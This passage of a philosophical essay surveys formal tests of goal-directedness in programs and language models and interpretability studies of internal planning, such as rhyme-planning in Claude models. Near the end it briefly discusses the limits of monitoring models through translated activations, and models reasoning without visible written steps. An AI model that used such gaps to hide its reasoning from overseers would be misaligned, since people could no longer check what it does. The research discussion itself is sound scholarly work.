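| Condition | Can a program meet it? | On whose view | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief and a desire justify the act and cause it in the right way | In a crude form, if its states count as beliefs and desires | Davidson's account, as Berkich applies it to the Mars rovers | Changing only the stored goal or belief changes the act to suit, and not through a malfunction |
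| The question "Why?" applies | Partly: SHRDLU could answer until it reached the user's request | Anscombe's test | Its answers match what produced the act, and it rejects the question for effects it did not know about |
| Intentions settle questions and constrain later plans | Yes | Bratman, Israel and Pollack; *DiPRA* | It keeps the goal when a plan fails, rejects options that clash with it, and reconsiders when it has grounds to |
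| The agent can fail by a standard of its own | A thermostat can't. A complex machine with a function perhaps can | Hurley, extended from animals to machines | We can distinguish poor pursuit of one goal from good pursuit of another |
| The agent recognises reasons as reasons | Open, and the delivery robot does not | O'Brien, for one kind of agent | It judges whether a consideration counts for or against an act, and can criticise what it did |
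| Reasons do not suffice for the act | No, unless it is conscious | Searle | A discovery about how consciousness affects what a system does. Random choices would not be enough |
| The agent has alternatives | Yes, even if the program is deterministic | List | Explaining it as an agent that chooses works clearly better than any other explanation |
| The agent has a first-person perspective | Not a robust one. A rudimentary one may be possible | Baker for the first; Berkich for the second | For the rudimentary kind, information about itself directly guides what it does |
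| The agent has some independence from the goals it was given | It can choose smaller goals but not its ultimate ones | Popa | It holds back a goal from its designers because of something it has learned, and not by chance |

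## Telling from behaviour whether a system has goals

Testing several of these conditions requires opening a program and changing the goal stored in it. Anyone who can't do that has to go by what the system does, as Dennett's observer does. Since 2009, several research groups have developed mathematical versions of the intentional stance. These let an observer calculate which goal a system is most likely pursuing, or how strongly its behaviour suggests that it has one at all.

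### From a path to a goal

A planning program starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other by doing this in reverse: they see a path and ask which goal would have made it likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

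where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is how likely the goal seemed before anything moved. The one before it depends on the assumption that agents usually take efficient routes. In the model, an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where an action is more valuable the less it will cost to reach the goal after taking it. An agent with a high β nearly always takes the best step, and one with a β of zero moves at random.

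Baker and her colleagues built mazes to test whether people infer a thing's goal from its whole path or simply assume that it wants whatever it is moving towards. Sixteen people watched a dot move towards one of three marked goals. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, behind a wall that rose from the bottom edge. In some mazes the wall had a gap, and the shortest way to B led through it. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, although the dot's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. Bayes' rule gives about that ratio if, for example, a dot heading for A would go round with probability 0.8 and a dot heading for B with probability 0.4.

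The predictions that best matched people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.97, came from a model in which the dot could occasionally change its goal. But a simple rule based only on the dot's last move reached 0.96, because all the models made similar predictions in most of the mazes. The difference was larger in a second experiment, in which people saw the whole path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.95 for the changing-goal model, 0.91 for the last-move rule, and less than 0.6 for models with a single fixed goal. So the evidence that people take the whole path into account comes mostly from a small number of ambiguous cases.

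The experimenters had told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. Neither they nor the model had to decide whether a dot had a goal, only which goal it had. The same formula would also assign a goal to a leaf blowing across a courtyard.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supplied the missing alternative. They call a system a device if we describe it directly, by which outputs follow which inputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that it pursues. Any system can have both descriptions, so the observer calculates how probable each makes the behaviour she has seen:

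P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability that the agent models give to the behaviour, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is the same for the device models. The formula assumes that agent and device were equally likely to begin with. An observer who thinks otherwise can use the more general form:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × M_g / M_d

Suppose a robot is crossing a room, and the agent model gives each of its moves a probability of 0.9 while the device model gives each 0.5. After ten moves, the evidence favours the agent model by (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. If the observer started with even odds, she should be 99.7 per cent sure that she is watching an agent. If she started at 1 to 100, because few of the machines she meets pursue goals, the odds are only about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78 per cent. Ten more moves of the same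 kind would raise them to about 1,275 to 1, so her initial doubts matter much less as the record gets longer.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices could react only to the square in front and their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different devices. Their agents headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the evidence favoured an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the method still classified it as an agent, because a device would have been very unlikely to get there. The method classified a triangle as a device if it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. It did the same for a triangle that set off for one balloon and then turned towards another, until the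 researchers allowed their agents to change goals.

The paper's subtitle calls this a *relative* definition of agency, and the result depends heavily on which models the observer compares. If the observer considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, which is a natural choice, some of those programs will contain a planner. A device description that includes a planner can imitate any agent with no further penalty, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They then have to handicap the agents, since otherwise nearly everything might look like one. An essay on Dennett, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, recommends that we stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what we know. That fits these calculations,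 because two observers with different models can both calculate correctly and still disagree.

### If its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. The paper objects that a test like Orseau's, which considers only what a system actually does, might mistake a rock that happens to block a pipe for an agent that wants to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, a plumber who knew this would choose a bigger plug, but the rock would stay as it is, so it doesn't meet the paper's definition.

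Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can set off to the left or the right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that finds this out over repeated trials should start choosing left. In symbols, the experimenter is looking for two sets of effects, e and e′, such that

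P(policy | do(effects = e)) ≠ P(policy | do(effects = e′))

where "do" means that she sets the effects herself and holds everything else fixed.

A policy might also change for some unrelated reason, so she tests what happens when the mouse's choice affects nothing. If the mouse still responds to changes in the ice or the cheese, it was not adapting for the sake of the results. A similar check separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it wanted to be on a particular square only as a way of getting cheese.

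This definition excludes the rock, and it works even for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, which gives Orseau's comparison almost no evidence to use. But it requires experiments, or at least good knowledge of how they would turn out. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure finds the right agents and goals also depends on several assumptions, including that every agent adopts the best available policy after every change. A mouse that loved cheese but was slow to learn about ice could fail the test.

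### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal when doing so helps us predict. They ask how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, their measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

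where E is the average over what the system actually does, and p_β is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), much as in Baker's model. The letters stand for maximum entropy goal-directedness. "Maximum entropy" means that, of all the policies that do equally well at the goal, the observer uses the most random one to make her predictions, so that she assumes nothing about the system except how successful it is. For a series of choices, she adds up the terms.

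Another mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best β makes the model give that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. One that moved at random would score zero, as would any system whose actions could not affect the cheese. A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative. The researchers accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they mention that the score could be made negative in such cases.

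The researchers tested the measure in a small simulated world, where a program has to walk beside a cliff to a goal square while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They first made the program move at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and the score fell towards zero as the random moves increased. They then had the program move perfectly but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the goal fell again, because a bigger target is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. When they instead used a neural network to find whichever goal best predicted the program's moves, the score stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest goal squares, as if only those were its goal.

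The score therefore measures how much evidence there is for a goal, not how much the system wants it. It also depends on which goals the observer considers. If she leaves out the right one, a single-minded agent may score close to zero. If she includes the system's own outputs among the things it might care about, any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, because one can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

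### A thermostat and a table of answers

The four accounts give different results for a thermostat, and also for Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table.

| Account | Thermostat | Block's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | The method would find its likeliest goal, but only because it assumes that there is one | The same |
| Orseau and colleagues | A borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple | As much an agent as a person who gave the same replies |
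| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent by itself, but an agent if we include its designers | Probably the same |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The highest possible score for keeping the room at its set temperature, if it never switches wrongly | The same score as a person who gave the same replies |

Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on whenever the room is cold, so it fails their test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They say much the same of most programs trained by trial and error. After training, the program can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different program. Hurley likewise looked to an animal's history to decide what counts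 as a mistake for it. By MacDermott's measure, the thermostat with the cooler would keep its top score, because it now reliably does the worst thing for the temperature. Making the score negative would fix that, but the example shows how little the score has to do with anything we would call wanting a warm room.

Block's objection to defining intelligence by behaviour applies fully to Orseau's and MacDermott's measures, since both are calculated from behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues seem to accept this. One of their examples is a neural network from AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The network can play well by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. They treat it as an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

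Kenton's account looks stricter because nothing in Block's table ever changes, but it excludes the machine only if we have some independent reason to treat the machine differently from a person. If the judge types that from now on "yes" will mean "no", the machine will have suitable replies ready, because the programmers will have foreseen the message. We could say that the machine's policy has adapted, or that it has one fixed policy that covers this message and all the others. We could also describe a person as having one fixed policy, an unimaginably long list of what she would do after every possible history.

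One such reason might lie inside the machine. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would if the agent could observe its situation only partly. They ignore how the system came to exist. Block's machine could perhaps pass this test too, since its place in the table records everything the judge has typed. On their definition, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation as influencing the world, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

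### Language models with blocks and keys

A system may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the motivation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved had it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

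In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could using two blocks from a small simulated set. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a random error of around 10 per cent each time. The researchers first tested, as a separate task, how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, then used that accuracy to calculate how tall its towers should be. A model would score 0.75 if its towers averaged 16.5 cm, when random towers averaged 15 cm and its accuracy allowed an average of 17 cm. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its accuracy allows.

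They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, said it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of each model. Those models are now several generations old, so the particular scores matter less than the method.

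The method assumes that the model understands how the small steps fit into the large task, and the researchers' reading of the logs mostly supports this. It also considers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures once may then be trying half-heartedly to build the tower, or it may be pursuing brevity very well. Hurley raised the same problem about a thermostat that is set to 20 degrees but settles at 17.

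In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B steer a character through mazes. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was apparently responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

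The model's moves are compatible with two explanations. It may have acquired a slight desire for keys, or it may have wanted only to reach the goal and planned badly because keys are usually worth having.

### Wanting something and planning badly

An observer might hope that more evidence would settle such cases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't, however much of it she sees. They treat an agent as a pair: a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a pair that fits:

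p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function R, some planner p produces that policy from R. A man who loses every game of chess may want to win and play terribly, or he may want to lose and be very good at it. If the pair (p, R) fits his behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which he wants the opposite and always acts against what he wants.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider this remedy. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But three absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. In one, the agent wants nothing and its planner produces the policy regardless. In another, the agent is perfectly rational and wants, at each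 moment, to do exactly what it does. In the third, both the planner and the reward are reversed, so the agent always does what it least wants to do.

A sensible account of a person has to contain much more. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what people want from this bias has to specify how strong it is in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, though they do not prove this. The reversed pair is clearly about as simple as the sensible one, because two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. This could be serious for a machine that tries to learn what people want by watching them, because whatever it does, some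 reward function that fits their behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

This is also a difficulty for Dennett's criterion, on which a believer is anything we can predict well by treating it as rational. Dennett's two interpreters of Ella eventually made different predictions, but we would always predict the same behaviour from the chess player and his reversed double, so predictive success can't favour one over the other. Dennett's rule that we should attribute the desires an agent ought to have does exclude the double, but we apply that rule before we make any predictions.

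Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and think that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The formal measures also contain such assumptions. Baker, Orseau and MacDermott all fix the planner in advance by assuming that agents do what serves their goals, apart from random errors. That is reasonable for dots in mazes, but people's errors are often systematic. If the woman with the umbrella forgot it every Tuesday, an observer who expected only random errors would begin to infer that she liked getting wet on Tuesdays. Other researchers have built particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and then inferred a person's biases and preferences together, which works if they have chosen the right biases. Everitt and colleagues measure a model's competence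 separately, so they have to assume that it tries about as hard as it can on the short tasks. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who designs the test environments could in principle identify a goal from behaviour, provided that the agent sees everything, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly. They doubt that these conditions hold for agents built on language models.

The theorem is only about behaviour, so evidence from inside the system can help. An engineer who finds a stored goal in the delivery robot, and a separate procedure that searches for ways to reach it, can dismiss the idea that the robot's planner ignores what it wants. She still has to assume that the robot wants what it searches for rather than dreads it, but few people would object. Nobody has labelled the parts of a language model as goals or search procedures, so researchers have to look for them. Arghal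 and colleagues trained small programs to read the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map of where the character and the goal were, and the model's moves broadly agreed with it. If a move looks wrong in the real maze but right on the recovered map, the model is more likely to have been mistaken about where things were than to have wanted something else.

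## Language models described at Marr's levels

Several researchers who study the inside of language models have taken their idea of what to look for from David Marr. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply all three of his levels to trained networks. They argue that methods from psychology should help, because psychologists have long had to study minds from the outside.

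### Predicting errors from the training task

Ku and colleagues begin with the task that developers set, because it is the one thing about a model that people have written down exactly. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. In the main phase of training, its penalty at each step is

−log₂ P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

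The penalty is 1 bit if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1 in 2, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 1 in 100. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues drew a prediction from this and tested it in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). ("Autoregression" is another name for predicting the next token.) They expected a model to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks such as counting, where that should make no difference. Their argument was Bayesian:

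P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a list contains 29 letters and a model counts them imprecisely, so its count favours 29 over 30 by only 3 to 1. If 30 appears ten times as often as 29 in text, the combined odds favour 30 by 10 to 3, and the model will probably give the wrong answer. An exact count would rule out 30 however common it was. So the prediction depends on the model's procedure being imperfect as well as on its training task.

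GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, performed as predicted. It counted correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent when it was 29. It decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that an early version of the first such model, OpenAI's o1, still showed this effect. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

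The accuracy of o1 depended less on how common the *task* was than that of earlier models. It formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letter with 99.9 per cent, though it used far more tokens for the second-letter version. It was clearly better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order only when the words all began with "i", which made sorting harder.

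Several generations of reasoning models have followed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the effect remains. But token counts may offer a way to look for it in a model that rarely makes mistakes, since the model may use more tokens to reach a correct answer when that answer is unlikely.

Ku and colleagues also use the top level in a second way, which resembles Marr's cash register. Marr compared addition with what shoppers expect of a bill, and two of Ku's co-authors, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, compared GPT-4's estimates with the rules of probability. For any events A and B, coherent estimates must satisfy

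P(A) + P(not A) − 1 = 0

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The probabilities that it will rain and that it won't should add up to 100 per cent, so a forecaster who puts them at 70 and 40 per cent is over by 10 percentage points. GPT-4's estimates broke such rules systematically, in much the same pattern as people's do. When the researchers repeated a question, GPT-4's answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do.

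This similarity is weak evidence that GPT-4 and people estimate probabilities in the same way, because a model trained on what people write could learn the pattern of their errors without sharing the cause. A model's answers also depend on how researchers put the question. In another study, language models choosing between gambles almost always took the one with the higher expected winnings if they reasoned in writing first. Without that step, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Ku and colleagues compare this difference to the one between a speaker's competence and her performance. Researchers can't tell from one set of incoherent answers which function a model can compute.

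### Errors and similarities as clues to the procedure

At the algorithmic level, researchers have to infer a language model's procedure. If a developer keeps a model's internal values secret, researchers can infer the procedure only from the model's behaviour, as psychologists did before they could record from the brain.

Some errors are evidence of how information is stored. If someone sees a red square and a blue circle and later remembers a red circle, she has probably stored colours and shapes separately and recombined them wrongly. If she had stored each object as a single unit, she might have forgotten one, but she would have had no reason to mix up their features. Declan Campbell and colleagues found that models that take images as well as text make this kind of error, and make it more often when the objects share more features. The models could easily find an object that was unlike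 all the others, but they got worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grew. People show the same pattern when they have to take in a whole scene at once. This suggests that the models build objects out of reusable features and process many objects in parallel.

Similarity judgements can reveal how a system arranges a whole set of items. Researchers ask for a rating of each pair, then use multidimensional scaling to place the items in a space so that the most similar ones are closest together. People judge two musical notes to be less alike the further apart they are in pitch, except that notes an octave apart seem more alike again. The notes therefore have to lie on a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase, with each note directly above the same note an octave lower. Raja Marjieh and colleagues also got a helix from a language model's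 ratings, and GPT-4's ratings of colours produced the colour wheel.

But people have written a great deal about octaves and colour wheels, so a model could have learned from that text to give these ratings without using a helix or a wheel for anything else. Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgements break rules that all distances obey, such as the rule that A is as far from B as B is from A. If he is right, a map of points can't be quite the right account of what produces those judgements.

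Indirect questions can also reveal associations that a model's direct answers don't. When researchers asked GPT-4 whether women are bad at management, it warned against stereotypes. But when they asked it to match each word in a list with "Julia" or "Ben", it often matched "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben. A theory based only on the direct answers would have missed this association. The researchers found that it also affected the model's later decisions.

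### Reading an internal state and changing it

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can test such inferences directly. A modern language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token.

In probing, researchers train a small program to read some fact from a model's activations, as Arghal and colleagues did with the layout of a maze. If the program succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact, but the model may not use that information.

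Probing can also find things that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan involves so many tests that some will give a positive result by chance, and the usual methods did not correct for this. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers can get plausible explanations from networks with random values that have learned nothing. They say this problem also affects some explanations based on interventions, and they recommend testing every explanation against specific alternatives.

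An intervention changes an activation while leaving the input unchanged. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might have memorised the answer, Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found a group of internal features, patterns of activity associated with particular concepts, that seemed to stand for Texas. They suppressed that group and activated the features for California, which they had identified by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

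Lindsey and colleagues had labelled the features before they measured the effects, and it is hard to see how a mislabelled pattern in a random network would produce the right city. So the model did take a middle step, although they found that it also used a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They could sometimes substitute places that were not US states, but this took a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fitted the procedure less well.

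### A rhyme chosen in advance

The same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, they expected it to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

Individual units in a network often serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Many of the important ones were active on the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later made "rabbit" more likely.

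The substitute copies the model imperfectly, so the researchers tested this account on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model much more often ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit". When they added a feature for "green" from a different poem, the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same changes at other tokens had no effect.

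A change in the last word doesn't by itself rule out improvisation, because a model could store the required sound at the line break and use it only at the end. The words before it are better evidence. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". So the planned word had affected how the model built the line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence came from a few examples in one model whose internal values are not public. They separate two parts of planning. In forward planning, a model forms a state that encodes something about a later word, and in backward planning it uses that state to choose the words in between. They tested 23 open models, with between 1 and 32 billion adjustable values, on first lines from ten families of rhymes. For each pair of families,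 they calculated

change = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old one)

and added the result at a single token at or near the end of the first line. In one case, the first line ended in "wing" and the unaltered model finished the couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the altered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one normally did.

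To test backward planning, researchers gave each model the second lines of couplets it had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked it to complete them. Every model produced the original rhyme word more often than chance would predict, even though the line it rhymed with was gone, so the middle of the second line was already leading up to that word.

They also asked questions with one-word answers, such as "whale" or "elephant". In English, the choice between "a" and "an" comes before the noun but depends on how the noun begins. When the researchers pushed a model from one answer towards the other, this choice also shifted.

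Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a newer model using a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one network to describe an activation in English and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 with the same line about the carrot, the description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model. The model then most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

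Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the others without planning ahead, or the method failed to detect the plan.

### Choosing where one level ends

The "rabbit" state does not clearly belong to any one of Marr's levels. Marr put representations at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues discuss internal representations mainly under implementation, because researchers find them as patterns of activity across units, but they acknowledge that these two levels are hard to separate in neural networks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, identify the substrate with computer hardware and its logic gates. By that standard, the artificial units are part of a program rather than the substrate, since the same network can run on different chips.

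Angelou calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when people apply it to language models. Programmers use the phrase for a simplified description that is meant to hide the details beneath it but sometimes does not. Tokens are a good example. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, a model receives "unhappiness" as three tokens, "un", "h" and "appiness", each with an identifying number. The numbers do not show which letters the tokens contain, which could make the letters hard to count. Tokenization could belong to the algorithmic level, because it is a way of representing words that may make some tasks harder, just as Roman numerals make multiplication awkward. It could also belong to the implementation level, because developers divide text this way largely for efficiency and could change the method without changing the task.

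Angelou recommends a pragmatist approach inspired by the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience. This seems sensible for tokens. An explanation of why a model miscounts letters has to include the fact that it receives text as tokens, whichever level that fact is assigned to, but an explanation of how it chose a rhyme may not need to.

The top level has a difficulty of its own, because predicting text is only the first stage of training. Developers then train a model to follow instructions and to produce answers that human raters prefer. They train reasoning models further to solve problems. In training by reward, the model changes so as to increase

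E[R(answer)]

where R is the score that an answer receives and E is the average over the answers the model gives. This can call for a different function from the first stage. Suppose that 40 per cent of the web pages that discuss a certain question give the same wrong answer. A pure predictor of those pages should give that answer a probability of 0.4. A model that scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else should never give it.

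McCoy and colleagues conclude that an analysis of an AI system has to consider every kind of training it has had. Their o1 results fit this, since o1 was much better than earlier models at rare tasks but still sensitive to how likely an answer was. But OpenAI had not described o1's training in full, so McCoy and colleagues had to assume it included a lot of text prediction.

Even a complete list of training tasks would not show which function the trained network computes. A training objective explains why the network came to compute something like that function, so it is closer to Poggio's levels of learning and evolution. Marr also wanted a precise description of the function itself, and nobody has one for a large language model.

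### Full accounts and translations

For several years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to describe the lower levels in full by breaking networks into understandable components and explaining how the components interact. In 2025, the method used in the rhyme study gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

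Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar move away from full reverse engineering.

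Part of Lindsey's reason for the change is that people may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so an observer who relied on what it wrote would miss much of the procedure.

A translation may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their two networks only to make the reconstructed activation match the original as closely as possible, which doesn't require the text to be true. The descriptions preserved 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations but sometimes included false details. If a passage referred to a historical dynasty, for example, the description might wrongly say that it named a particular king. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

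Even a correct translation would provide less than Marr asked for at the algorithmic level. It can show that the line break in the couplet carries information about a rabbit, but not how the model got from "grab it" to "rabbit" or how it used that word to build the line. The earlier study roughly described those steps for one couplet.

### How far there is a psychological level

A psychological description of people is useful because it is true of many people whose brains differ in detail. Some descriptions of language models now also hold across models that differ internally. The 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested have different internal values, yet the description "it settles on a rhyme and writes towards it" predicted what would happen when the researchers intervened in them. The models share a general design and were trained on similar text, so this is a more modest kind of multiple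 realisability than one that spans human and octopus brains.

Within a single model, some states also seem to represent a concept rather than a particular word. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for largeness whatever language a question is in, then translates the result into that language. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

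*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to map a whole psychological level. The researchers grouped the features of a small open model into 270 "parcels", including one for analysing contradictions, and linked these to abilities such as understanding language. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones did. They also found partly similar parcels in two other models. But they took their list of abilities from existing literature and based their four-layer hierarchy on a scheme for classifying human thinking. McDermott's warning about naming a variable GOAL applies to their labels too. The suppression tests are good evidence that the parcels do different jobs, but weaker evidence that those jobs match their names.

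I think this is enough to say that language models have a psychological level for some tasks, such as recalling a capital in two steps or preparing a rhyme. In these cases, researchers have found states with identifiable content, changed them, and got the behaviour one would expect from the content. This is better evidence than psychologists usually have about people, but it doesn't settle whether such states amount to beliefs or intentions.

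No comparable account exists for most of what models do. Nobody could yet list all the steps by which the travel agent program got from a forecast for Bergen to an umbrella in the order. But a researcher with access to the model could look for a state that stands for rain, replace it with one for sunshine, and see whether the umbrella disappears from the order.

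## Whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions

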